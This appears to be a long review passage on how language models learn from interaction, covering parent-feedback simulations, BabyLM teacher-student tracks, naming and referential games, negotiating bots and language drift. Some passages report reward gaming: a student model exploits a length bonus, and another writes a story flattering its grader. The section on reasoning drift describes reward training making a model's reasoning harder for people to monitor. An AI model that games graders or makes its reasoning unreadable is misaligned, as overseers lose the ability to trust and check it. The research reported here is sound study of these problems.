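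Suppose a boy at the zoo says "he is a lion" and his mother replies "he is a lion". His sentence has three pairs: pronoun and auxiliary verb, auxiliary verb and article, article and noun. The reply has the same three, so the score is 1. If he says "he a lion" and she gives the same reply, his sentence has two pairs, and only the article and noun pair is also in hers, so the score is 1/3. The correct sentence scores higher even though her reply is the same, because she speaks correctly and correct sentences resemble what she says.

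Marcus had used this point as an objection. He argued that because nearly everything parents say is grammatical, their repetitions will match children's grammatical sentences more often whether or not the parents are reacting to mistakes. Liu and colleagues think the same fact is why this feedback could work, since parents can support grammar without meaning to teach it. The two views are compatible, because a learner can use the score even though it is little evidence of whether parents notice errors. Much of the score's information comes from the parent's own grammar, so it is closer to a demonstration of grammatical speech than to a sign of approval.

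Rewarding relevance probably did harm because parents often correct a mistake while keeping the meaning. "He a lion" and "yes, he is a lion" mean nearly the same thing, so a reward for similar meaning can reinforce the error. After this training, the model produced "he a lion" and "a big flower red". It also used more content words, such as nouns, and a more varied vocabulary than it did with the other reactions. Relevant replies may therefore help children's vocabulary, as some studies of families suggest, without improving their grammar.

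Warmth made the model's sentences longer, as in "and then i will put it in it". Longer sentences leave more room for mistakes, but the analysis allowed for length, so length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that affection encourages children to vocalise more, which might help them with the sounds of the language.

The gains from reused patterns should also be treated with some caution. Typical sentences from that model were "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "you are a good boy". It also produced "we are a good boy", which suggests that it was filling in a template. A learner can become more grammatical by keeping to sentence types it has already mastered. Liu and colleagues reply that some narrowing is expected when a learner stops making errors, and that the model with the idealised reward improved most on minimal pairs even though its output was the least varied.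 The classifier is also fallible, since it passed "yes a banana puppy" as grammatical.

There is another possible reason for the flat scores on minimal pairs. The tests mostly cover the rules that linguists argue about, whereas reward acts only on mistakes the learner actually makes. Fourtassi (2026), presenting this line of research at a seminar, described children's speech as a window into their early forms and errors. A test built around those errors might show an improvement that BLiMP misses, and Liu and colleagues leave building one to future work. (What a gain in production without a gain on minimal pairs says about a learner's knowledge is partly a question about testing.)

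### Learning to be understood

In these experiments, the learner completed isolated sentences and received no reply. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) gave a learner a simulated parent to talk to. The learner was a network with 2.9 million weights, trained on about 725,000 words of speech addressed to babies under one year old. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the parent in about 200 play scenes, such as exploring a box of fabric squares and plastic spoons. Each conversation lasted 25 turns.

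In a separate request, Gemini played a teacher watching the conversation and rated how easy the learner's last remark was to understand, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this role because they expected a "parent" to be too generous. The rating was the reward, and the learner's weights changed after every five remarks. The parent spoke to the learner as if it were aging from 12 months at the start of training to 36 months at the end.

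The ratings rose by about 12 points over roughly 4,000 rounds, though they varied so much between conversations that training time explained only a tenth of the variation. The learner's remarks also became steadily but only slightly more like those of real 20-month-olds, with a gain of at most 0.06 on either of two measures on which identical meanings score 1.

Grammar showed no such trend. The network's internal grouping of words into nouns, verbs and other classes was exactly as good after the conversations as before. It chose the right form of a made-up word, such as "wugs" for two of a thing called a wug, in 5 of 11 cases before the conversations and 4 of 11 after, when guessing would get about half right. Eleven cases are too few to detect a modest improvement, but there was no sign of one in the other measures either. The network's accuracy at picking the odd word out of three stayed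 at about 51%, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

The rating scheme accounts for much of this. Xu and colleagues told Gemini that a remark could be perfectly intelligible without being well formed. Real listeners also understand imperfect grammar, so a child who says "two shoe" still gets her shoes. The need to be understood pushes her to correct her grammar only where a mistake would change the meaning, as it would if she swapped the nouns in "the dog chased the cat". The learner also couldn't learn from the parent's good English, because during the conversations it trained only on its reward, not on predicting what the parent said.

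Even the gain in intelligibility is hard to interpret, because Gemini both supplied the reward and rated the results. GPT-4's ratings of 125 of the remarks correlated with Gemini's at 0.57. A learner could therefore raise its rating partly by producing remarks that Gemini rates higher than another model would.

In 2025, Stöpler and colleagues tried a related reward and also saw no improvement on grammar tests. Their speaker earned the reward when a listener could answer a question from what the speaker had said.

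### Corrections from a larger model

Parents show whether they understood a child's sentence, and they can also supply a better version of it. A large language model can supply better versions of a small model's sentences thousands of times an hour. The 2025 BabyLM competition opened a separate track for this kind of teaching.

Under the rules set out by Charpentier and colleagues, a student model could receive at most 100 million words, whether from books and transcripts or from its teacher, and produce at most 100 million of its own. Entrants had to pick the teacher from a short list of models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and could train it further as they liked. The teacher could score the student's writing, comment on it or write new material in response. But entrants could not show the student the teacher's internal workings or its probabilities for each next word, because these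 would convey far more than a conversation could.

The word limit applies only to the student model. The teacher model was trained on far more text than any child hears, and that knowledge shapes every correction. The setup is a fair model of childhood, because a parent also knows the language already, but it is a less fair test of how much text a machine needs in total.

In the organisers' baseline, which entrants tried to beat, a standard GPT-2 student works through the corpus in 20 rounds, with new text in each.

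1. The student receives the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher, Llama 3.1, receives both and writes a corrected continuation that should be grammatical, coherent and relevant. If the student's text makes no sense, the teacher writes its own.
3. The student goes over the passage and the teacher's continuation seven times, learning by next-word prediction.
4. The student makes two more passes, this time comparing the two continuations and learning to prefer the teacher's.

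The last step uses a method called SimPO. For each continuation, take the average of the log-probabilities that the student assigns to its tokens. Call the average *a* for the teacher's version and *b* for the student's own. The penalty is

L = −log σ(βa − βb − γ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the organisers set β to 2 and γ to 1. Suppose the student finds its own version more natural, with *a* = −3 and *b* = −2. The number in brackets is −6 + 4 − 1 = −3, which σ turns into 0.047, and the penalty is 3.05. If training reverses the two averages, the number in brackets becomes 1 and the penalty falls to 0.31. The constant γ means that a tie is not enough. The organisers also add a small amount of ordinary prediction on the teacher's version, which helps to keep the student's language stable.

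The student's own text serves as the bad example, so the penalty targets mistakes the student really makes. Reading alone couldn't provide this. Comparing the student's text with the teacher's version also shows roughly where the problem lies, which a "what?" does not, because the parts the teacher left alone appear in both.

Much of the baseline is still exposure to language. Seven of the nine passes are plain prediction, and half of each passage comes unchanged from the corpus. In the first round the student has learned nothing, so its continuations must be gibberish and the teacher has to invent its own. The teacher's instructions end with a request for "your own completion", and whenever the teacher writes one, it is demonstrating the language rather than correcting the student.

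### One opening, 331,200 stories

The winner of the track used ratings instead of corrections. In Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, the student begins every story with the same words, which end "once upon a time, in a faraway land", and continues for up to 90 tokens. Llama 3.1 rates the result from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: readability, which here mainly means correct grammar, narrative coherence, and creativity. The reward is

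R = [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 × L/100] / 1.4 + r

where the three *s* are the teacher's scores, L is the length of the story and *r* discourages the student from moving too far from the language it learned by reading. Leaving *r* aside, a story that scores 2, 3 and 3 and has a length of 76 earns (0.89 + 0.30)/1.4, or 0.85. The student never learns which criterion earned the points.

The bonus for length rewards even nonsense, so a story of length 90 that scores zero on everything still gets 0.26. A student that had read only 20 million words came to rely on this bonus. Its stories grew longer while the teacher's scores for them stayed near zero. Students that had read 90 or 200 million words improved most. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a learner needs between 20 and 50 million words before this kind of feedback helps. Liu and colleagues' models benefited after 1 million, but they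 only had to complete short sentences from a small vocabulary.

One million words of interactive input improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of extra reading. After practice, the student that had read 90 million words averaged 2.3 points out of 9, more than a student that had read 500 million words scored without practice.

This saving is real but narrower than it sounds. The corpus contained only 90 million words, so the extra 410 million were repeats of the same texts. The practised student had told 331,200 stories, all from a single opening, to the same teacher that later graded it, while the other student had never tried this. The million words of input come to about three per story, which matches the three scores each story received. The student therefore received hardly any new language, but it produced about 20 million words of its own. That practice took 20 hours of computing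 on one chip, whereas reading 900 million words had taken less than 10.

The stories are not good. The best one from the student trained on 90 million words includes the line "she had never seen a star light thunder escort". The student trained on the most text earned its highest reward for a story about how great a story was, which includes the words "you have told us a great story". Mayer Martins and colleagues note that this appeals directly to the grader. They chose this teacher over two smaller models because its ratings agreed best with their own view of the stories, but they acknowledge that further checks against human ratings would strengthen the method.

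Readability improved least. Even the student that had read 900 million words rarely got 2 points for it, and its accuracy on BLiMP was 77.52% before the storytelling and 77.53% after. The biggest change on any of the competition's accuracy tests was in tracking which objects are in which box, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. A coherent story also requires keeping track of people and things, so this skill may have carried over from the stories.

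### What the teachers added to the overall score

The competition's final score is the average of two other scores. One covers language tasks, such as minimal pairs and answering questions about a text. The other measures how closely the model resembles people, for example whether the words that slow human readers down are also hard for the model.

| Model | Learned from | Language tasks | Likeness to people | Average |
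|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Reading only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, organisers' baseline | Reading and corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, storytelling winner | Reading and ratings | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Reading only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The winner scored 0.3 points higher than the baseline. Both student models trained with teachers scored slightly higher overall than the GPT-2 trained only on text, but lower on language tasks, so their entire advantage came from the scores for human-likeness.

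For the winner, little of that advantage came from the teacher. Its designers had trained it with different settings from the organisers' GPT-2, including a learning rate ten times higher. One test compares a model's preferences with people's on whether a made-up adjective such as "cormasive" should become "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". The organisers' GPT-2 has a correlation of 0.50 with people's preferences, while the winner's was 0.70 before the storytelling and 0.71 after it. The average of all the task scores that Mayer Martins and colleagues publish is about 37.3 before the storytelling and 37.7 after it (the official figure is 37.6). So the ratings added less than half a point, mostly from keeping track of the boxes.

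One would expect a small gain from this design, because the teacher rewarded storytelling and nearly all the tests measure something else. The feedback also came only after the student had read its corpus ten times and learned most of what a model of that kind could learn from it.

GPT-BERT's lead of about six points has a different cause. Its architecture is better suited to small amounts of text, and it learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words in the middle of a passage. These changes raised scores far more than adding a teacher to an ordinary model did. The scores don't show whether a teacher would also help GPT-BERT.

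Feedback helps most with the skills it targets. Charpentier and colleagues describe an entry by Padovani and colleagues in which a model learned to prefer real replies from conversations between children and caregivers over unsuitable ones. The model got better at choosing the right reply, but its BLiMP scores did not change. When Padovani and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the results were mixed and the model sometimes became unstable.

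### Keeping a conversation going

A story is a single long turn, but in a conversation each remark has to fit the one before. Models of this size are bad at this. When Salhan and colleagues asked one what it liked to do in summer, it repeated the question and then output that winter was about to begin, and another replied "What's the matter?"

One study used preferences to train a student model to continue a conversation. The student, already trained on 100 million words, received two turns from a recorded telephone call and produced the next one. The teacher model, Llama 3.1, wrote a better reply, and the student was trained to prefer that reply to its own, over five rounds with different calls. The researchers compared two versions of the method, and the one they expected to keep the student closer to the teacher's wording did slightly better on measures of coherence.

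People then judged ten conversations of eight turns each. The better students' conversations were grammatical and their sentences connected with one another, but the conversations failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and overall coherence. Although the students had learned what replies look like, they had not learned to answer what the other speaker said.

On BLiMP, how the students were built seems to matter much more than the feedback. The best of these students scored 75.7%, compared with 70.5% for the researchers' baseline, a gain in grammar that the other experiments did not find. But every student built to read 1,024 tokens at a time scored between 75.0% and 76.0%, whatever its teacher did, and those built for 4,096 tokens scored about 56%.

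A second experiment drew on the idea that children learn best from language slightly beyond their present level. A different teacher produced five replies each time and picked one at a set level of difficulty, using the scale that language schools use for adult learners. The level rose from round to round in one run and fell in another. Neither order brought consistent gains. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the teacher had only five replies to choose from and changed the level on a fixed schedule, whereas a parent responds to how the child is doing. Salhan and colleagues suggest that the students had only demonstrations to copy and no feedback, but they describe students learning from preferences in both experiments.

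Some student models trained on the official BabyLM texts could produce insults and hate speech, which made long conversations with a teacher hard to sustain. Gul and colleagues report that a later analysis found more of this language in the BabyLM corpus than in the text used to train some larger models. The organisers cleaned the corpus for 2026.

They also abolished the separate interaction track that year. Gul and colleagues say that it drew too few entries and that no interactive model outperformed those in the main text-only track. Both reasons need some qualification. The interaction track attracted four teams, as many as the main track for 100 million words. The storytelling model averaged 37.6, above the main track's two winners (36.6 and 35.5) but below a model submitted to the accompanying workshop (39.0) and well below GPT-BERT.

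The competition still allows teaching by a larger model, according to its website, BabyLM (2026), and the correction method is now a baseline for the main tracks. But the words a student produces now count towards the total it may process in training, along with the words it reads. Under this rule, the 2025 winner would have to read 20 million fewer words to make room for the 20 million words of stories it produced.

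## What language do agents develop when only success at a task counts?

In nearly all the experiments so far, one side of the conversation already knew the language. Some researchers instead take agents (programs that act on their own) with no words in common, give them a task that requires communication, and study the code that develops. This work explains how a group can come to share a vocabulary, and why a model that already produces good English can lose it when training rewards only results.

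### How a group settles on a word

Luc Steels devised the naming game in the mid-1990s to study how a vocabulary could arise without anyone in charge. The simplest version comes from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006). A group of agents needs a name for one object, and each agent starts with an empty list of words. In each game, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random.

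1. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the game fails and the hearer adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer has the word, the game succeeds and both agents delete every other word.

Three agents might play as follows.

| Game | What happens | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "bolu" and says it to B | bolu | bolu | empty |
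| 2 | C invents "tiga" and says it to A | bolu, tiga | bolu | tiga |
| 3 | A says "bolu" to C | bolu, tiga | bolu | tiga, bolu |
| 4 | B says "bolu" to C, which has it | bolu, tiga | bolu | bolu |
| 5 | A says "bolu" to B, which has it | bolu | bolu | bolu |

In the last game A could equally have picked "tiga". B would then have added it, and the agents would have needed more games to agree. But they are certain to agree eventually. From any position, one agent might by chance speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. However unlikely this is, it will happen if the games go on long enough.

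Large groups reach agreement late and suddenly. With 1,000 agents, about 500 different words are in use at the peak. After 10,000 games, when each agent has played about 20 times, only 3% of games succeed. Later, one word becomes more common than the others and quickly replaces them. The number of games needed to reach agreement grows roughly as the group's size to the power 1.5, so a group ten times as large needs about 32 times as many games, or about three times as many per agent.

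### Picking out an object

In the naming game, the agents already know which object they are naming. In a referential game, the speaker sees a target among several objects and sends a symbol, and the listener has to pick the target. The agents are usually neural networks, and their symbols mean nothing at first.

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues trained populations of agents this way on colour patches and photographs. Many earlier studies used a single pair of networks, or networks that could only speak or only listen. Here every agent both speaks and listens, and no agent has access to another's internal workings.

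Each agent computes a similarity between every symbol and every object in view. When speaking, it favours symbols that fit the target much better than they fit anything else. Suppose the target is a dark blue patch beside a light blue one. A symbol with a similarity of 3 to the target and 2.8 to the other patch has an advantage of 0.2. One with similarities of 2 and 0.5 has an advantage of 1.5, so the speaker will probably choose it.

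If the listener picks correctly, training makes the speaker more likely to use that symbol again; otherwise the speaker stays the same. The listener learns either way, because it finds out which object was the target. It becomes more likely to pick that object when it hears the symbol again, and to use the symbol for that object when its turn comes to speak. This imitation lets a symbol spread through the group.

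The method worked in large populations. Toquebiau and colleagues found that codes were easier to learn when more of the agents used the same symbols. This makes sense, since a newcomer who hears ten speakers use ten different names for one object learns little from any of them.

### Codes with and without parts

Those agents send one symbol at a time, so their code can't have grammar. Suppose instead that agents send two letters and there are four objects. Either of these codes would work.

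| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ko | ko |
| Red square | ki | ti |
| Blue circle | to | ki |
| Blue square | ti | to |

The first code is compositional because each part of a name has its own meaning: "k" is red, "t" is blue, "o" is a circle and "i" is a square. In the second code, "o" appears in the names of the red circle and the blue square, which have nothing in common. If someone calls a green circle "go", users of the first code can work out that a green square is "gi", but users of the second code can't.

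Both codes earn full reward because every object has its own name, so the listener always picks correctly. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names, 8 are compositional. With three colours and three shapes, only 72 of the 362,880 ways are compositional, or one in 5,040, so a pair of agents that chose a working code at random would almost never choose a compositional one.

A standard measure of this structure is topographic similarity, the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form. Here, the difference in meaning between two objects is the number of properties that differ, and the difference in form is the number of letters that differ in their names. In the first code, the red circle and the red square differ in one property and one letter, and the red circle and the blue square differ in two of each. The counts match for all six pairs, so the correlation is 1. In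 the second code, the red circle and the red square differ in one property but two letters, and the correlation across all pairs is −0.5.

Since reward doesn't favour the first code, agents need some other pressure to develop it, such as a shortage of words. In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two networks exchange messages about objects that each had a colour, a shape and a style. When there were enough symbols for every object, the networks used them as arbitrary labels. They named the properties separately only after the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed one network's memory of earlier turns.

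The need for new learners to pick up the language is another pressure toward compositionality. With ten colours and ten shapes, a newcomer has to learn 100 separate names in an arbitrary code but only 20 parts in a compositional one, and as few as ten examples could cover those parts. If each generation hears only some of the names, the arbitrary names it doesn't hear are lost, but learners can rebuild a regular pattern from the examples they do hear. Toquebiau and colleagues describe this bottleneck as a central idea in earlier simulations of how languages evolve.

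Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained on enough objects could name new combinations of properties, much as the curious robots did better with a larger vocabulary. Networks with less compositional codes could do this too, and compositional codes had a clear advantage only when new networks had to learn them. Compositionality may therefore matter less for communicating than for passing a language on to new learners.

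People who teach a computer also seem to do better with regular language. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016), 100 people taught a program to rearrange blocks in a game called SHRDLURN. The program knew no words at first, and the players could use any language they liked. Those who built their commands from reusable parts and avoided synonyms tended to do better.

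### Learning an existing language in a shared scene

Steels's games can also have a tutor who already knows English, but the learner still has to work out meanings from whether communication succeeds.

In *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (Spranger, 2016), one humanoid robot teaches another words such as "left" and "near". They take turns as speaker. In each game, the speaker describes a block and the hearer points at the block it identifies. If the hearer picks the wrong block, the speaker points at the right one. The first time the learner hears "left", the game fails and the tutor points at the block. The learner stores that block's direction as a first guess at the meaning. After each later success, it averages in another direction, and the guess moves towards the tutor's definition of exactly 90 degrees.

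The learner communicated successfully after about 25 games. Spranger ran the games on recordings from more than 800 real scenes, not live on the robots. The learner began with no words, but it had three ready-made kinds of meaning to fill in, based on distance, direction from the robot, or direction from a marker on the wall. When it didn't know which kind a word belonged to, it tried all three and kept the one that best singled out the block.

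Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that machines should learn grammar this way as well. In one line of experiments from their group, a tutor asks a question about a picture of simple shapes, such as "how many blocks are there?" Each question corresponds to a query, in this case a small program that selects the blocks and counts them. The tutor gives the learner the right answer, say three, but not the query, so the learner has to search for a query that produces that answer. If the picture also contains three red things, "count the red things" fits equally well, and only further pictures can rule it out.

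Once the learner has a likely query for "how many blocks are there?" and another for "how many spheres are there?", it compares the two question-query pairs. The questions differ in one word and the queries in one step, so it stores the pattern "how many … are there?", with "blocks" and "spheres" as words that can fill the slot. This is close to the usage-based account of how children learn grammar.

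These learners start with no English, but they have built-in linguistic modules that determine what kind of grammar they can learn. According to the survey *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024), the researchers supply a format for grammatical patterns that pair a form with a meaning, and a scoring system through which successful patterns replace competing ones. The learner also starts with a procedure for finding slots and with the basic operations, such as selecting and counting, that it uses to build queries.

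Beuls and Van Eecke argue that the result is fundamentally different from what a large language model knows. It is easier to inspect, because each pattern is explicitly linked to something in the scene. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Van Eecke's university, goes further in a summary, promising fewer invented facts and lower use of data and energy. Experiments with questions about coloured shapes can't establish those benefits, because most questions people ask a chatbot come with no picture to check the answer against.

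### Conventions among language models

Naming games between large language models can show whether a group will agree on a convention that nobody chose, but not how words first arise, because the models already know a language. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model play in random pairs. Each picks a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters match and losing 50 if they don't. The model's weights never change. Each copy's prompt includes a record of its last five games but no mention that it belongs to a group.

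All four models tested reached agreement, three of them by round 15, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. The groups also favoured some letters over others, even when single agents showed no preference. With the letters Q and M, for example, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which isn't reliably different from chance. The preference appeared once the agents had a history of games. After two failures in which the latest partner had said M, an agent switched to M 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it switched to Q only 45% of the time. Such small differences add up over many games, so you can't tell what a group of copies of a model will settle on by testing one copy.

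Agents that never change their choice can overturn an established convention if there are enough of them. The share needed ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that two models switched when the minority was 20%, five needed a minority of 30% or more, two never switched, and two formed no convention at all. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that when different models play together, the group adopts the stronger model's choice, apparently because stronger models stick more firmly to whatever is most common in their memory.

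Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may have read about such games in training and be reproducing the known result. They add that agreement is trivial if agents repeat whatever worked last time. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that, when asked, the models describe the game as having only two players. If every pair stuck to its first success, the group would split among several letters and never agree. A memorised result also would not explain why a stubborn minority can reverse the group's choice.

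The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, since the models could not have learned from any text to settle on M. The critics' objection is still reasonable for individual behaviour. Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after 99.4% of successes, much as agents in the original naming game keep only the winning word, and switched letters after 97.3% of failures. The models probably learned these habits from their training text.

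### The negotiating bots

Those models couldn't drift away from English, because their weights were fixed and they could choose only letters. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained networks that were free to change their language. Two agents negotiated over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, which the other couldn't see. It scored up to 10 points for its share, or nothing if they failed to agree.

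The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers then rewarded them for their scores. When both agents learned from reward at the same time, their language moved away from English. A report by Kahn (2026), *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes the line "i i can i i i everything else" and explains it as a claim to three items, with the rest for the partner.

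Facebook's researchers changed the bots' training and carried on, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and many suggested that it acted out of fear. When the fact-checking site BOOM contacted the author of an early article about the bots, the author agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed them and not shut them down.

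After the change, only one agent learned from reward, while its partner stayed fixed as a network that imitated people, so garbled English no longer brought reward. The learning agent also received one update from the human conversations after every four updates from reward. Its perplexity on people's messages still rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which may reflect a change in negotiating strategy as well as in language.

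The trained agent beat the imitating network by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged only 4.3 points, compared with the imitating network's 4.7, because it closed fewer deals. Part of what it had learned from practicing with one artificial partner was how to handle that partner. It outscored people, by 4.6 points to 4.2, only when it also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue.

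### Holding a model to its original language

Researchers call this movement away from ordinary usage "language drift". It has the same cause as the arbitrary codes for circles and squares. The reward depends on the outcome, and many messages can produce the same outcome.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game in which one network turns French into English and a second turns that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted away from normal usage. An extra reward for likely English sentences helped preserve the grammar somewhat, but not the meaning, so the researchers also required the English to match a picture.

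The usual remedy today is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reward stage, and training maximises

average reward − β × Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to an utterance y, and π₀(y) is the frozen copy's probability for it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that gave the curious robots their reward for surprise. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The constant β sets how much this matters. Nobody can add up every possible utterance, so in practice developers estimate the sum from the utterances the model actually produces, as *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes for a model that works on chemical catalysts.

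With this penalty, the best possible model gives each utterance its original probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a plain English offer starts out 10,000 times as likely as a garbled one, and both earn 1 point. Reward alone gives no reason to prefer either, but with the penalty the plain offer stays 10,000 times as likely, because both probabilities are multiplied by the same amount.

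The penalty lowers the model's score when unusual language earns more. Suppose the garbled offer earns 2 points and the plain one 1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the garbled offer over the plain one by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which makes the garbled offer twice as likely. With β at 0.2, the odds rise only by a factor of 148, so the plain offer stays 67 times as likely and the model misses most of the extra point. The penalty applies equally to bad English and to a good idea that the original model would rarely have produced. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found that a small model learned arithmetic more efficiently when they relaxed the penalty at the few tokens that decided whether an answer was right.

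### Drift in models that reason

Drift is now a practical problem for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often reward only the final answer, so the reasoning can change. This matters for safety because people read the reasoning to check what a model is doing.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. To measure drift, they tested whether other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned from reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

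Before training, Qwen already produced a right answer to about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% and 3% for the other two models. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from three models and one set of problems. Sullivan and Koller also used a training method that normally has no divergence penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the drift.

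Copies of Llama and of Gemma trained separately on reward were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. The language had drifted differently in each run. A developer therefore can't assume that another copy of the same model can follow what a drifted copy writes.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they infer that better performance may require giving up readable reasoning. The proof supports this inference less than it seems to, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people get a problem right 90% of the time and a model improves from 99.9% to 99.9999%, its drift from people rises from 0.37 to 1.06, even if its reasoning stays in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the reasoning need not change, but they reply that if a model gave right answers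 after human-like wrong reasoning on problems too hard for people, its words would have changed their meaning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from 2025, provides more direct evidence of a tradeoff between readability and performance. It was trained to reason using rewards, and it mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning. When its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell. Even this may not be drift in the full sense, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

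## Can a model that is already fluent keep learning from conversation?

Rewarding a fluent model for results can pull it away from ordinary language, but it may also teach the model to make better use of what people tell it. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman a recipe for almond cake, and she replies that her daughter is allergic to nuts. The chatbot will probably avoid nuts for the rest of the conversation, because her reply is part of the text it uses to predict its next words. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the next conversation starts without that information. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, but this doesn't change the weights either. To make a lasting change to the model, developers have to train the weights, which affects everyone's later conversations.

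Even in-context learning can fail. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user responds to a long explanation with "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation, but another left it unchanged and promised to be concise in future.

### Learning from games

In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained models on games played through conversation. In Taboo, one player describes a word such as "ugly" without using "unattractive" or the other forbidden words, and a partner guesses it. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word and finds out after each guess which letters are right. A program called the game master gives each player instructions, passes messages between them, and ends the game if someone breaks the rules. It also computes the score, so nobody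 has to judge the language.

The researchers turned these scores into training in three ways:

- **Imitation.** The model learns to predict the moves in about 7,000 successful games that other models played.
- **Preference training.** The model learns to prefer a successful game to a failed one, or a move from a successful game to an alternative at the same point.
- **Online reinforcement learning.** The model plays each game eight times, taking both roles, and learns from its own scores.

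The online method, GRPO, compares each game with the other seven:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight games score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each win gets an advantage of 1.73, which makes all its moves more likely, and each loss gets −0.58. If all eight games are losses, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a model that can already win occasionally.

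Horst and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on seven games, then tested it on new rounds of those games and on eight other games. The game score multiplies the share of games completed within the rules by the average quality of play. Before training, the model completed 58.5% of the seven games with an average quality of 33.2, for a score of 19.4.

| Training | Trained games, new rounds | Unseen games | General knowledge and reasoning | Following instructions |
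|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then preferences between whole games | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| Imitation, then preferences between moves | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Imitation, then online reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

Imitation, a form of exposure, doubled the score on familiar games but damaged general skills. Playing helped less with familiar games, but it improved scores on unseen ones and did almost no damage to general skills. When online learning followed imitation, the score on familiar games fell from 40.1 to 24.3 while general knowledge recovered, so the second stage may have undone much of the first.

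Horst and colleagues conclude that only the online method carried over to new games, but their larger model, a Llama with 70 billion weights, is an exception. It improved on unseen games from 47.4 to 54.4 through imitation alone, although its general knowledge score fell from 60.6 to 44.9. They did not have the resources to try online learning at that size.

### The LM Playschool results

Playpen became the basis of a competition, LM Playschool, which tests whether learning in multi-step conversation makes models better at acting on a user's behalf. Teams could start from any model and train it in any way. The organisers then tested the trained model on hidden games and compared it with the original. The LMP 2026 Organizing Committee (2026) scheduled the accompanying workshop for 28 October at EMNLP, a language-processing conference in Budapest.

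*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) gives the official results for all eleven submitted models. The table shows the best model from each of the eight teams, with the change from its starting model in brackets.

| Team | Weights, billions | Hidden rounds of known games | Unseen kinds of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLP | 9 | 59.2 (+18.1) | 22.1 (−2.8) |
| SLED-BSU | 27 | 56.4 (−8.0) | 30.0 (−13.5) |
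| DAIR | 2 | 50.8 (+37.3) | 14.6 (+10.8) |
| CityUoL | 2 | 46.3 (+32.9) | 10.3 (+6.5) |
| Dialogue Architects | 9 | 43.1 (+2.0) | 23.4 (−1.5) |
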